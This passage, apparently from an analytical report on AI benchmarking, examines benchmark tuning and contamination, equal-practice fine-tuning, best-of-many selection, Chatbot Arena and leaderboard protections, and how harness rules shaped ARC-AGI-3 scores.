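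The team could copy only part of TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA excluded many draft questions because a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available answered them correctly. The comparison therefore covers only misconception questions that had not been filtered this way. Testers who may want a twin later should keep their instructions to writers, their rejected drafts and, if possible, any model they used for filtering.

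People can serve as a control for difficulty, because they have not trained on the old test. A tester can estimate

tuning ≈ (model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score).

Suppose a model scores 95% on the 273 published Winograd sentences and 86% on 273 new ones, while people score 94% and 91%. The estimated effect of tuning is the model's 9-point drop minus people's 3-point drop, or 6 points. The standard error of the model's drop alone is about 2.5 points, so even this fairly large effect would be barely distinguishable from chance. The estimate also assumes that the new sentences' extra difficulty affects models and people equally.

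### Changing the names and numbers

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Most models did better on the original 100 than on a typical set of variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers, mostly at Apple, suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and could not do genuine logical reasoning.

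Other researchers have disputed this, partly because the new numbers were often larger. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* examines a template about toys. The original problem has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. The post estimates that the model Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is about three-quarters the size of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole test, although other templates may differ.

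The drops were also less certain than they seemed. According to ICLR Blogposts, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the test on 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows each template its own difficulty. It found a significant difference for eight models, but four of those differences were no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers.

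Scores may have dropped even where the drop wasn't statistically significant. A score of 80% on the 100 original problems has a standard error of 4 points, and adding variants doesn't reduce it. ICLR Blogposts analysed seven models from different families together and found weak evidence of a general drop. Many 2024 models probably lost a few points on the variants, partly because the numbers were larger.

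Długosz and colleagues also looked for the causes by changing the format of the answers. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the variants when it could write a program and leave the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic. Another small model, Gemma-2b, no longer did worse when the examples in its prompt listed the known quantities before solving the problem. It may have been matching numbers to the wrong objects. These diagnoses are tentative, because changing the format can affect a model in other ways.

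### Adding an irrelevant detail

*GSM-Symbolic* found that every model did worse on math problems when an irrelevant clause was added, and one lost over 65 points. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. An ICLR Blogposts article confirmed that the drops in score were far too large to be due to chance.

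*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) casts doubt on the explanation by repeating the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 clauses in the same style. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was really irrelevant and approved only 117. One rejected clause said that officials had reclassified three of a player's baskets as worth two points instead of three, which could change the total. On problems with the approved clauses, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

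The study used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the model's good performance on the approved clauses can't be due to later progress in AI. The ambiguity of the clauses therefore probably explains much of GPT-4o's drop from 94.9% to 63.0% in the original study.

But the clauses were not Apple's, and a model selected which ones to keep. It may have favoured clauses that models easily ignore. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the clauses, it approved 36% instead of 12%, but the drops were still not significant. Human judges would be a better check.

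Changing a Winograd schema requires the same care. A new name or an extra clause can make the referent unclear, and rewording can also force the tester to change the scoring method, as it did in the study by Gevers and colleagues. The tester should give the changed sentences to new readers and compare how far their scores fall with how far the models' scores fall.

Even well-made variants cannot detect every kind of tuning. *Soft contamination* examines training material that matches test questions in content but not in wording. Such material can also improve a model's answers to questions of the same type that have no counterpart in the training data. The model may then do equally well on the old test, its variants and a fresh twin.

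### Giving every model the same practice

Testers can deal with unequal practice by giving all the models more practice. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

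The researchers tested 56 base models, which are language models without further training to follow instructions. They wanted to know whether models trained after November 2023 were better than older ones or only better prepared. To allow for differences in the amount of computing used for training, they fitted the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is the computing used to train it. c is the point above which models do better than guessing, r is the score from guessing, and α measures how quickly accuracy then rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing.

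The newer models led by 19 points on GSM8K and by 7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K and 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU. Both leads shrank to about half a point.

To check this interpretation using only the older models, the researchers fine-tuned copies of them. The copies gained a lead over the originals similar to the newer models' lead. That lead also vanished when the researchers gave both groups the same further training.

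| Comparison | Gap before equal practice | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 |

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. It used HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. In the standard version of both tests, the tester compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had almost no advantage in this version, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one. Since the questions required the same knowledge in both formats, much of the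 lead must have come from skill at multiple-choice tests.

This is clear evidence of tuning as defined here, because the score rose much more than the knowledge the test was meant to measure. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model that practises on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may really become better at mathematics. Older models could catch up when given the same material, but this doesn't show that the newer models' lead was false. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such training as acceptable or at least unavoidable, and don't call it cheating.

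### What equal practice does to rankings

Different tests often rank the same models differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked how much of this disagreement comes from differences in how much the models had trained for each test. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 tests, including WinoGrande and Word-in-Context, and compared the rankings before and after.

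The study measured agreement between two tests with *Kendall's τ*. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, meaning that two tests agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. For the two mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

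After equal practice, a single factor also accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. This factor was closely related to the amount of computing used to train each model. So when one model seems suited to mathematics and another to common sense, part of the difference may reflect what their developers had them practise.

These rankings measure *potential*, meaning how well a model can do after further training. This helps a company choosing a model to adapt to its own work. Someone who will use the model as sold needs to know how it performs without that training, because a model that can resolve pronouns only after training on 10,000 schemas can't yet resolve them for that user.

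The method also has practical limits. The study covered models with at most 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their commercial models. Many newer tests also have no training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tries to work around this by preparing models with reinforcement learning at test time, without a separate training set. On GSM8K and another mathematics test, MathQA, this brought the rankings closer together, much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

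Equal practice is unsuitable for a test of developer-aware generalization, such as ARC-AGI-3. Such a test is meant to measure how a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Equal practice would remove the advantage that some systems get from practicing more, but it would also make the tasks familiar.

For ordinary tests, equal practice might also reduce the incentive to tune. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a ranking as a game between developers and proves that current tests have no *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no developer can gain by changing strategy alone. At least one developer can therefore always gain by changing its strategy. With equal practice and under mild conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which models rank by their underlying quality. The proof is a good argument for the method, but it doesn't cover companies that refuse to allow fine-tuning.

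### The best of many attempts

Testing many variants and reporting the best also raises a score, by an amount that depends on the number of questions and variants. On a test with 400 questions, the score of a variant with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. On average, the best of 27 such variants will score about two standard errors, or 5 points, too high. The average excess is 3.8 points for 10 variants and 6.3 points for 100.

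This assumes that luck affects each variant's score independently. Variants of one model often fail on the same questions, so their scores tend to move together and luck creates smaller gaps between them. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the average excess for 27 variants falls by half, to 2.5 points.

Developers can avoid inflating a score through selection by choosing the best variant on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. If a developer has already reported the best score, a tester can estimate the inflation by giving the winning variant new questions of equal difficulty.

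### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows why it matters whether variants really differ. Meta tested 27 private variants there before launching Llama 4. Visitors to the site vote between pairs of unnamed models, and the site uses the votes to score each model. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* criticizes Chatbot Arena for letting a small group of companies test many models privately and publish only the best result. It names Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted several models to the real site and found that picking the best score could give an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

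The site's operators rejected the criticism, replying that all companies were welcome to submit models and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. They saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models, which the public couldn't use. They also objected to the simulation's assumptions.

As a rough check on the simulated gain, suppose that ten equally good models each receive 3,000 votes against well-measured opponents and win about half. The standard error of each score is about 6 points, so luck would put the highest score about 10 points too high. Luck alone would produce a 100-point gain only if each model had just 30 or so votes. A gain that large therefore requires either very few votes or real differences between the variants.

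If the variants do differ, choosing the best one can be a sensible way to develop a product, but the winner may only be better at attracting votes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site. New votes after the launch would remove the part of a score due to luck, but not the part due to this kind of tuning. The operators' argument about fairness doesn't address that problem, because equal access to private testing would let every company inflate its score in the same way.

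### Releasing fewer scores

Scores from repeated submissions can also help an entrant reconstruct the answers to a hidden test. Suppose an entrant submits 101 random answer sheets for 400 two-choice questions. Their scores will differ from 50% by about 2 percentage points on average. The entrant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all the sheets for each question. The resulting answers will be about 66% correct, even though the entrant has not read any of the questions.

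In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a way to run a public ranking that reveals less about the hidden test data. The ranking shows each entrant's best score. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the ranking shows the new score, rounded. Otherwise the old score stays, and the entrant learns only that the submission did not beat it by the required margin.

With a margin of 3 points, an entrant whose displayed score is 70% would still see 70% after a submission that scored 72%, but would see 74% after one that scored 74%. In the random-sheets example, the rule would hide all but a few scores, so the entrant would not know which sheets to reverse.

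Blum and Hardt proved that the ranking stays accurate even when entrants base each submission on earlier results. They also tested the method against practical attacks and on real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, which also hosts the ARC competition.

One person with many accounts can weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that keeping the error within ε when an entrant has M accounts requires a number of test questions roughly proportional to M/ε³. Ten accounts require about ten times as many questions as one account, and halving the permitted error requires eight times as many. The Ladder also doesn't prevent entrants from gaining from leaked questions or practice on similar ones, because it controls only what they learn from their scores.

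### Why reusing a test once did little harm

There is good evidence that fears about repeated testing were exaggerated, at least for older kinds of machine learning. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 Kaggle contests. During each contest, entrants repeatedly saw their scores on one part of the test, while the organizers kept another part hidden for the final ranking. Entrants who overfitted to the visible scores should have done much worse on the hidden part, but the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

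In the same year, Benjamin Recht and colleagues remade the test for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs but stayed in much the same order. Improvements on the old test came with larger improvements on the new one, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They might have mistaken this difference in difficulty for tuning if they had looked only at the drop in scores.

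Some of the conditions behind these results no longer hold for language models. Entrants in most of those contests trained on data the organizers supplied, and learned about the test answers mainly through their scores. A language model trained on web text may have seen the test questions and answers.

Developers can now also choose training text to suit a test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that compares documents with benchmark questions and uses the results to train a fast classifier. The classifier then picks out the most similar documents from a huge collection, by default the top 10% of the text. A limit on submissions would not prevent this, because developers can prepare a model this way without submitting any answers.

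A test's size also affects how much developers can gain by choosing the luckiest of many models. The standard ImageNet test had 50,000 photographs, so a score of 75% had a standard error of only 0.2 points, and choosing this way gained very little. On the 273 Winograd sentences, the same score has a standard error of 2.6 points. The reassuring results therefore apply best to contests with a large hidden test and fixed training data, and much less to a small public test of models trained on the Web.

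## Setting rules for the software around the model

Developers can also raise a score without changing the model, by improving its harness, the software around it. The harness has little effect when each question is a single sentence, but it has a large effect on ARC-AGI-3, where a model plays long games and has to keep track of what it has learned. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 public games with three different harnesses.

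### Games without instructions

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the test-taker sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move at a time. Each move is a press of one of up to five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shapes matter or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. Their public names are codes such as "ls20", because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

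The test-taker has to work out what each shape stands for, as in the legend puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Those puzzles come with solved examples, but here the test-taker can learn only by trying moves and watching what changes.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules learned so far. The designers ran programs that chose moves at random, and generally rejected a level if such a program would solve it more than once in 10,000 tries. They were more lenient about introductory levels, such as the first level of ls20, which random play solves about once in 355 tries.

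At least two human testers finished each game, but the games vary in difficulty. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten testers finished one public game, but only six of twelve finished another, tr87. The median attempt across all candidate games took 7.4 minutes.

### A score based on moves

The scoring rewards test-takers who learn a game in few moves. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many moves they made, and uses the middle person's count as the human baseline. If h is the baseline and a is the number of moves the system made, the level score is

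min(1.15, h ÷ a)².

If the baseline is 20 moves and a system takes 40, its level score is (20 ÷ 40)², or 25%. If it takes 100 moves, it scores 4%. Reasoning and other internal steps don't count as moves.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. If the system matches the baseline on the first three levels, scores 25% on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is

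(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 47%.

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky trick from dominating a game's score. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115% as the highest possible level score, but its formula squares the limit, which allows 132%. The discrepancy affects only how far a fast level can make up for a slow one, since no game can score above 100%.

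A score of 100% is well above what an ordinary person achieves. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%. Squaring explains part of the difference, since a person who takes 1.5 times the baseline number of moves gets only 44% for the level. The baseline also excludes everyone who failed to finish.

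To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because finishing that late would earn at most 4% of the level's marks. But if the cutoff ends the game, the model also loses its chance at the later levels, which carry more weight. A model that learns slowly and then plays well could therefore lose more marks than the foundation assumes.

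### The policy at launch

The foundation wanted its official scores to show how models handle games that nobody has prepared them for, so it gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and reported only scores on the semi-private games. Developers who had built their own harnesses could list their results on a separate community leaderboard, but the foundation doesn't normally verify those results.

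This policy exists because a score earned with a hand-built harness partly measures its builders' intelligence. The foundation compares its official test to testing a person who walks into its testing centre for the first time, without advice or outside tools. It wanted to exclude both harnesses built for particular games and those built for ARC-AGI-3 games in general.

The foundation based the policy partly on a trial in which researchers built harnesses using three public games, and the foundation then tested them on the rest. Duke University's harness let a model search its record of earlier moves by running Python code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to a near-perfect score on one game, a variant of tr87, but did not change its score on another, bp35. The foundation concluded that success on games the builders had seen does not carry over to unseen ones. Neither of these games was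 among the builders' three, so the two results support a weaker conclusion, that a harness can help greatly on one unseen game and not at all on another.

A commenter on the Hacker News thread *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* objected to the policy because a hidden test set should already penalize overfitted harnesses. It would penalize a harness built for particular games, but a harness that gives the model good general advice about such games could do well on hidden ones without helping the model at anything else. A tester who wants to measure general intelligence therefore still has a reason to exclude the second kind of harness.

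Under the official policy, the leading models scored below 1% on the semi-private games in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The policy cannot stop developers from training a model on similar games. The Decoder compared Opus 5's jump with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where the model improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of this type. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. The results from these two games are not enough to determine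 which explanation is right.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% hard to believe because the model had solved open math problems and finished Pokémon FireRed. Bigio and Sanders looked at its attempts and found two problems with the official harness.

After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64 × 64 grid takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most 42 complete grids. The foundation observed that one level of a public game took about 50 moves, so the start of that level could be deleted before a model finished it.

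OpenAI then ran the model with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called *compaction*, summarized old parts of the record instead of deleting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not publish a separate score for each setting, so it isn't clear which helped more.

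OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and the test used public games, but the comparison is still persuasive because the model and games stayed the same and OpenAI had not designed the settings specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Keeping a model's reasoning helps with any long task, so the 25-point rise is mostly not tuning as this report defines it. Discarding the reasoning also undermines the comparison with people, since a human tester can remember why they made the last move.

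According to The Decoder, the foundation defended its approach by saying that official scores come from a standardized setup, without provider-specific settings, so that readers can compare models. This is a good reason for a common harness. If every company chose its own settings, a higher score might come from better software and not a better model.

A common harness can still favour some models. If it deletes private reasoning, a model that does most of its planning in private loses more than one that writes its plans into its replies. People also disputed whether the foundation had connected to GPT-5.6 Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, the two companies' models did not have equal conditions even under the common rule.

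The test set matters in these comparisons too. The Decoder's headline presented OpenAI's result as a claim to have beaten Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on harder, semi-private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the new settings raised both scores by the same factor, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, still below Opus 5. This is a rough guess, but it shows why a tester shouldn't change the harness and the games at the same time.

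The dispute also makes it harder to explain failures by reading transcripts. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's earlier analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The foundation attributed the models' scores of below 1% to three recurring reasoning errors. Some of those errors may have been real weaknesses, but a model that cannot see its earlier plans may also appear to reason badly. A tester can separate the two causes by running the same games again with the plans available.

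### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Outside teams went much further than OpenAI. Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced a harness named Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In Schema, a model writes a program that simulates the game, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plans its moves inside the simulation. Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

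These scores include reruns of games that scored poorly the first time. Zeng and colleagues first ran every game with Opus 4.8, reran those that scored below 80 with Fable 5, and kept the higher score. For the other result, they reran the weak games with GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher reasoning setting. Retrying with a different model or setting is reasonable in practical use, but keeping the better of two scores inflates the total. This method also requires a score after the first attempt, which would not normally be available on a hidden test.

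Several other harnesses do as well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported public-game scores of 100% for Tycho, 99.9% for Retrodict and 99.0% for baseline1. NVIDIA's NOOA scored 85.1% for $332. DreamTeam, an earlier harness by some of the same researchers, had scored 38.1% for $18,000. But tools alone don't guarantee success. In May, the foundation adapted OpenClaw, an agent that has memory and can run code, and it scored only 5.2%.

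None of these scores measures how a system would do on unfamiliar games. The leaderboard includes the foundation's own "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3% with as much human knowledge as possible built into it. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) gives another example of knowledge coming from outside the model. An agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals for the games. An agent using Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, then scored 96.42% with those manuals. It had to read and apply them, but GPT-5.6 had already discovered most of what it needed to know.

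A harness does not have to include this kind of knowledge. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that lets the model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt while it plays. In earlier trials on two Pokémon games, the harness started with no hand-built tools or game-specific help. Its score is therefore less open to the objection that it measures the builders' intelligence, although the builders still decided what the model could store and change. The harness is listed on the community leaderboard with a score of 20.5% on the public games.

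### How the official rules changed

The foundation revised its procedure several times after launch. When it announced that Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the semi-private games, it also reported a new default prompt with an explicit invitation to carry notes forward. The original prompt had stated that a model's whole reply would reach the next turn, but some models may not have inferred that they could use this to take notes. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* adds that testing Opus 4.8 had cost more than $10,000, so future runs would have a hard cost limit for each game.

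By September the foundation was also using two harnesses. ARC Prize describes the *Standard* harness as a minimal interface that works the same way for every provider and lets a model keep notes of its choice. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the provider's own methods for managing a long record, including retaining private reasoning that outsiders can't read. This second harness gave OpenAI much of what it had asked for in July, and it fits the launch policy fairly well as long as the features are part of a general product and not written for the games.

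These changes affect the prompt, the spending limit and the harness, but not the formula for scoring moves. They still make scores from different months hard to compare, because a model that scored 1% in spring might have scored higher in autumn even if the model itself was the same.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the choice of harness could matter. All the scores below are from the semi-private games.

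| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The foundation's headline figures were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but they come from different levels of reasoning effort. When both used the same level, the gap was about 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium. More effort steadily improved scores with the Standard harness, perhaps because the model had to work so much out again from its notes. It made no clear difference with the Provider Adapter, where every score was close to 100%.

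GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it described the games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. This shorthand is useful only if the model can still interpret it later, so results could depend heavily on what the harness preserves.

By December, models from three companies had shown the same pattern. Faisal reports the scores below except for Fable 5.2's higher one, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. That table doesn't list the harness, but the 97.7% score presumably comes from the Provider Adapter because it is far above the model's Standard score. These are almost certainly semi-private results, since the foundation's official scores exclude the public games.

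| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### The contest with limited hardware

The foundation also ran a contest in which teams could build any harness but had to run it within fixed limits. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the prizes totalled $850,000, including $700,000 for a score of 100%. The research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on the private games, so nobody claimed the $700,000 prize. ARC Prize reported that Tufa Labs' winning entry at the June milestone had used a small open model that wrote and ran Python code.

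Frieder describes a leading contest entry that had nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. To fit these limits, the team had to compress an open model with 176 billion parameters. The system tried short series of moves and stored confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files, which remained when the model's working record filled up. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses hidden games.

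These scores weaken the foundation's early conclusion that gains from specially built harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The highest ARC-AGI-3 score for a DeepSeek model in ARC Prize's results table was 5.8%, so a good open model alone falls far short of 70%. But the contest doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, because entrants could also train their models for such games. Frieder's entry, for example, switched to further-trained model weights after six hours. A high contest score therefore shows that a team can prepare a system for new ARC-AGI-3 games, not that a model can play them without preparation.

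### Choosing a rule

A common harness is the best choice for a tester who wants to compare models under identical conditions. In December, three leading models' scores spanned 31 percentage points with the common harness, while their Provider Adapter scores were within 2.5 points of each other. But a wider spread doesn't always mean that a benchmark is better at distinguishing models on the ability it is meant to measure. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the common harness and 97.5% with better support for its memory, so most of its shortfall with the common harness doesn't reflect an inability to learn a new game. The lower score is still the relevant one for a tester who wants to know how well a model manages with only its own notes.

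Which model ranks higher also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under Standard conditions but trailed it by about two with the Provider Adapter. Even the 11-point lead is uncertain. If a model's scores on individual games have a standard deviation of 40 points, its average over 55 semi-private games has a standard error of 40 ÷ √55, or 5.4 points.

Letting each provider use its own harness produces fewer false failures and gives a better idea of how the product performs, but the benchmark also saturates sooner. Six models in the foundation's results table scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-3, so the test can no longer rank them well, though it still separates them from much weaker models. A company could also hide advice about the games in software that outsiders cannot inspect. The tester should accept only settings that ordinary customers can use, and check that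 they also help on unrelated long tasks.

Reporting both scores costs more, but the gap between them shows how much a model depends on the software around it. The comparison is valid only if both runs use the same model, games and reasoning effort. The two kinds of score also need separate rankings. The foundation's results table gives a single ARC-AGI-3 figure for each model without naming the harness, so readers can't tell whether Gemini 3.8 Flash's 35.0% and GPT-6's 99.95% were measured under the same conditions.

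Limits on spending or hardware stop teams from buying a higher score with more computing and make efficient methods stand out, but they can also hide what an expensive system can do. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000, which would exclude all eight GPT-6 Astra runs in the table above. A limit can also have unexpected effects on settings meant to save money. With the Standard harness, Astra needed more moves at medium effort than at maximum effort, so it cost nearly twice as much. A tester should therefore set the limit before seeing any results and report which runs reached it.

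The same rules matter for a test of words whose meaning changes during a long conversation. Suppose a model learns at the start that warehouse staff call the cellar "the attic", and 200 messages later has to find a ladder kept in "the attic". If the harness has deleted the definition, the model will probably look at the top of the building, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it can't set aside a word's usual meaning. The tester should save exactly what the model received with each question and exclude questions where necessary context was missing, unless the test is meant to measure how well the model keeps its own notes.

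## Deciding what a pass shows

A tester who has hidden the items and scored them in pairs still has to decide what a high score shows, and developers usually know long in advance that the test is coming. In *The flawed Turing test*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a pass is weaker evidence of intelligence if developers built the system to pass. He imagines a school inspector who finds that pupils do brilliantly on the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart, then learns that the principal expected these topics and that the school has taught nothing else for three years. The pupils have some skill, but their answers are no longer good evidence of their general education. By contrast, if a program designed to track rats across a city unexpectedly passed the Turing test, Armstrong would consider that strong evidence of intelligence.

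The effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a tester thinks a system has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent system would pass 90% of the time. If nobody prepared the system for the test, its chance of passing without general intelligence might be only 1%, and a pass would raise the tester's estimate from 10% to 91%. If developers spent a year preparing it, its chance of passing without general intelligence might be 60%, and a pass would raise the estimate only to 14%.

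### Looking for domains of stupidity

Armstrong's remedy was to test systems on tasks their developers hadn't prepared them for, such as calculus for a chatbot or conversation for a music program. In a follow-up post, *General intelligence test*, he defined a general intelligence as one that doesn't behave stupidly in a new environment. The tester should keep the choice of environment secret and feel free to change the rules.

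Commenters objected that people also fail in unfamiliar situations, even ordinary ones like finding a typo in a web page's code. Armstrong replied that general intelligence is a matter of degree. He also admitted that his criteria were unfair to machines and that he knew of no way to avoid both false passes and false failures. A tester can reduce the unfairness by giving people the same unfamiliar task and counting a machine's failure as stupid only if most of them succeed.

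A search for weak domains also has to be fairly long. If a system behaves stupidly in 5% of domains, a tester who tries 20 at random has a 36% chance of missing all of them. The tester would have to try 59 to bring that chance below 5%. This calculation holds only if the tester can choose domains at random, which requires some account of the full range of domains.

### Drawing tasks from everything computable

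The widest range anyone has proposed is every environment that a computer program can describe. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built a measure of intelligence on it. In their framework an environment sends an agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and earns a reward when it is right. Always guessing one is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent will change its guess if it notices that they are biased. The agent's score is

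Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each additional bit halves an environment's weight. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and this one favours agents that try simple explanations first.

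Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. Even a crude program that records which actions have earned rewards would beat it. Training a system for another complex task would gain its developers very little, because that task would have a small weight too.

However, nobody can calculate the score because, like Chollet's formula, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. A tester also cannot run infinitely many environments, so a practical test must use a limited sample, which developers can prepare for. Legg and Hutter compare this to testing whether a sequence of digits is random. For any fixed list of statistical checks, someone can construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. They conclude that researchers should keep the ideal definition and accept that every test of it will be imperfect.

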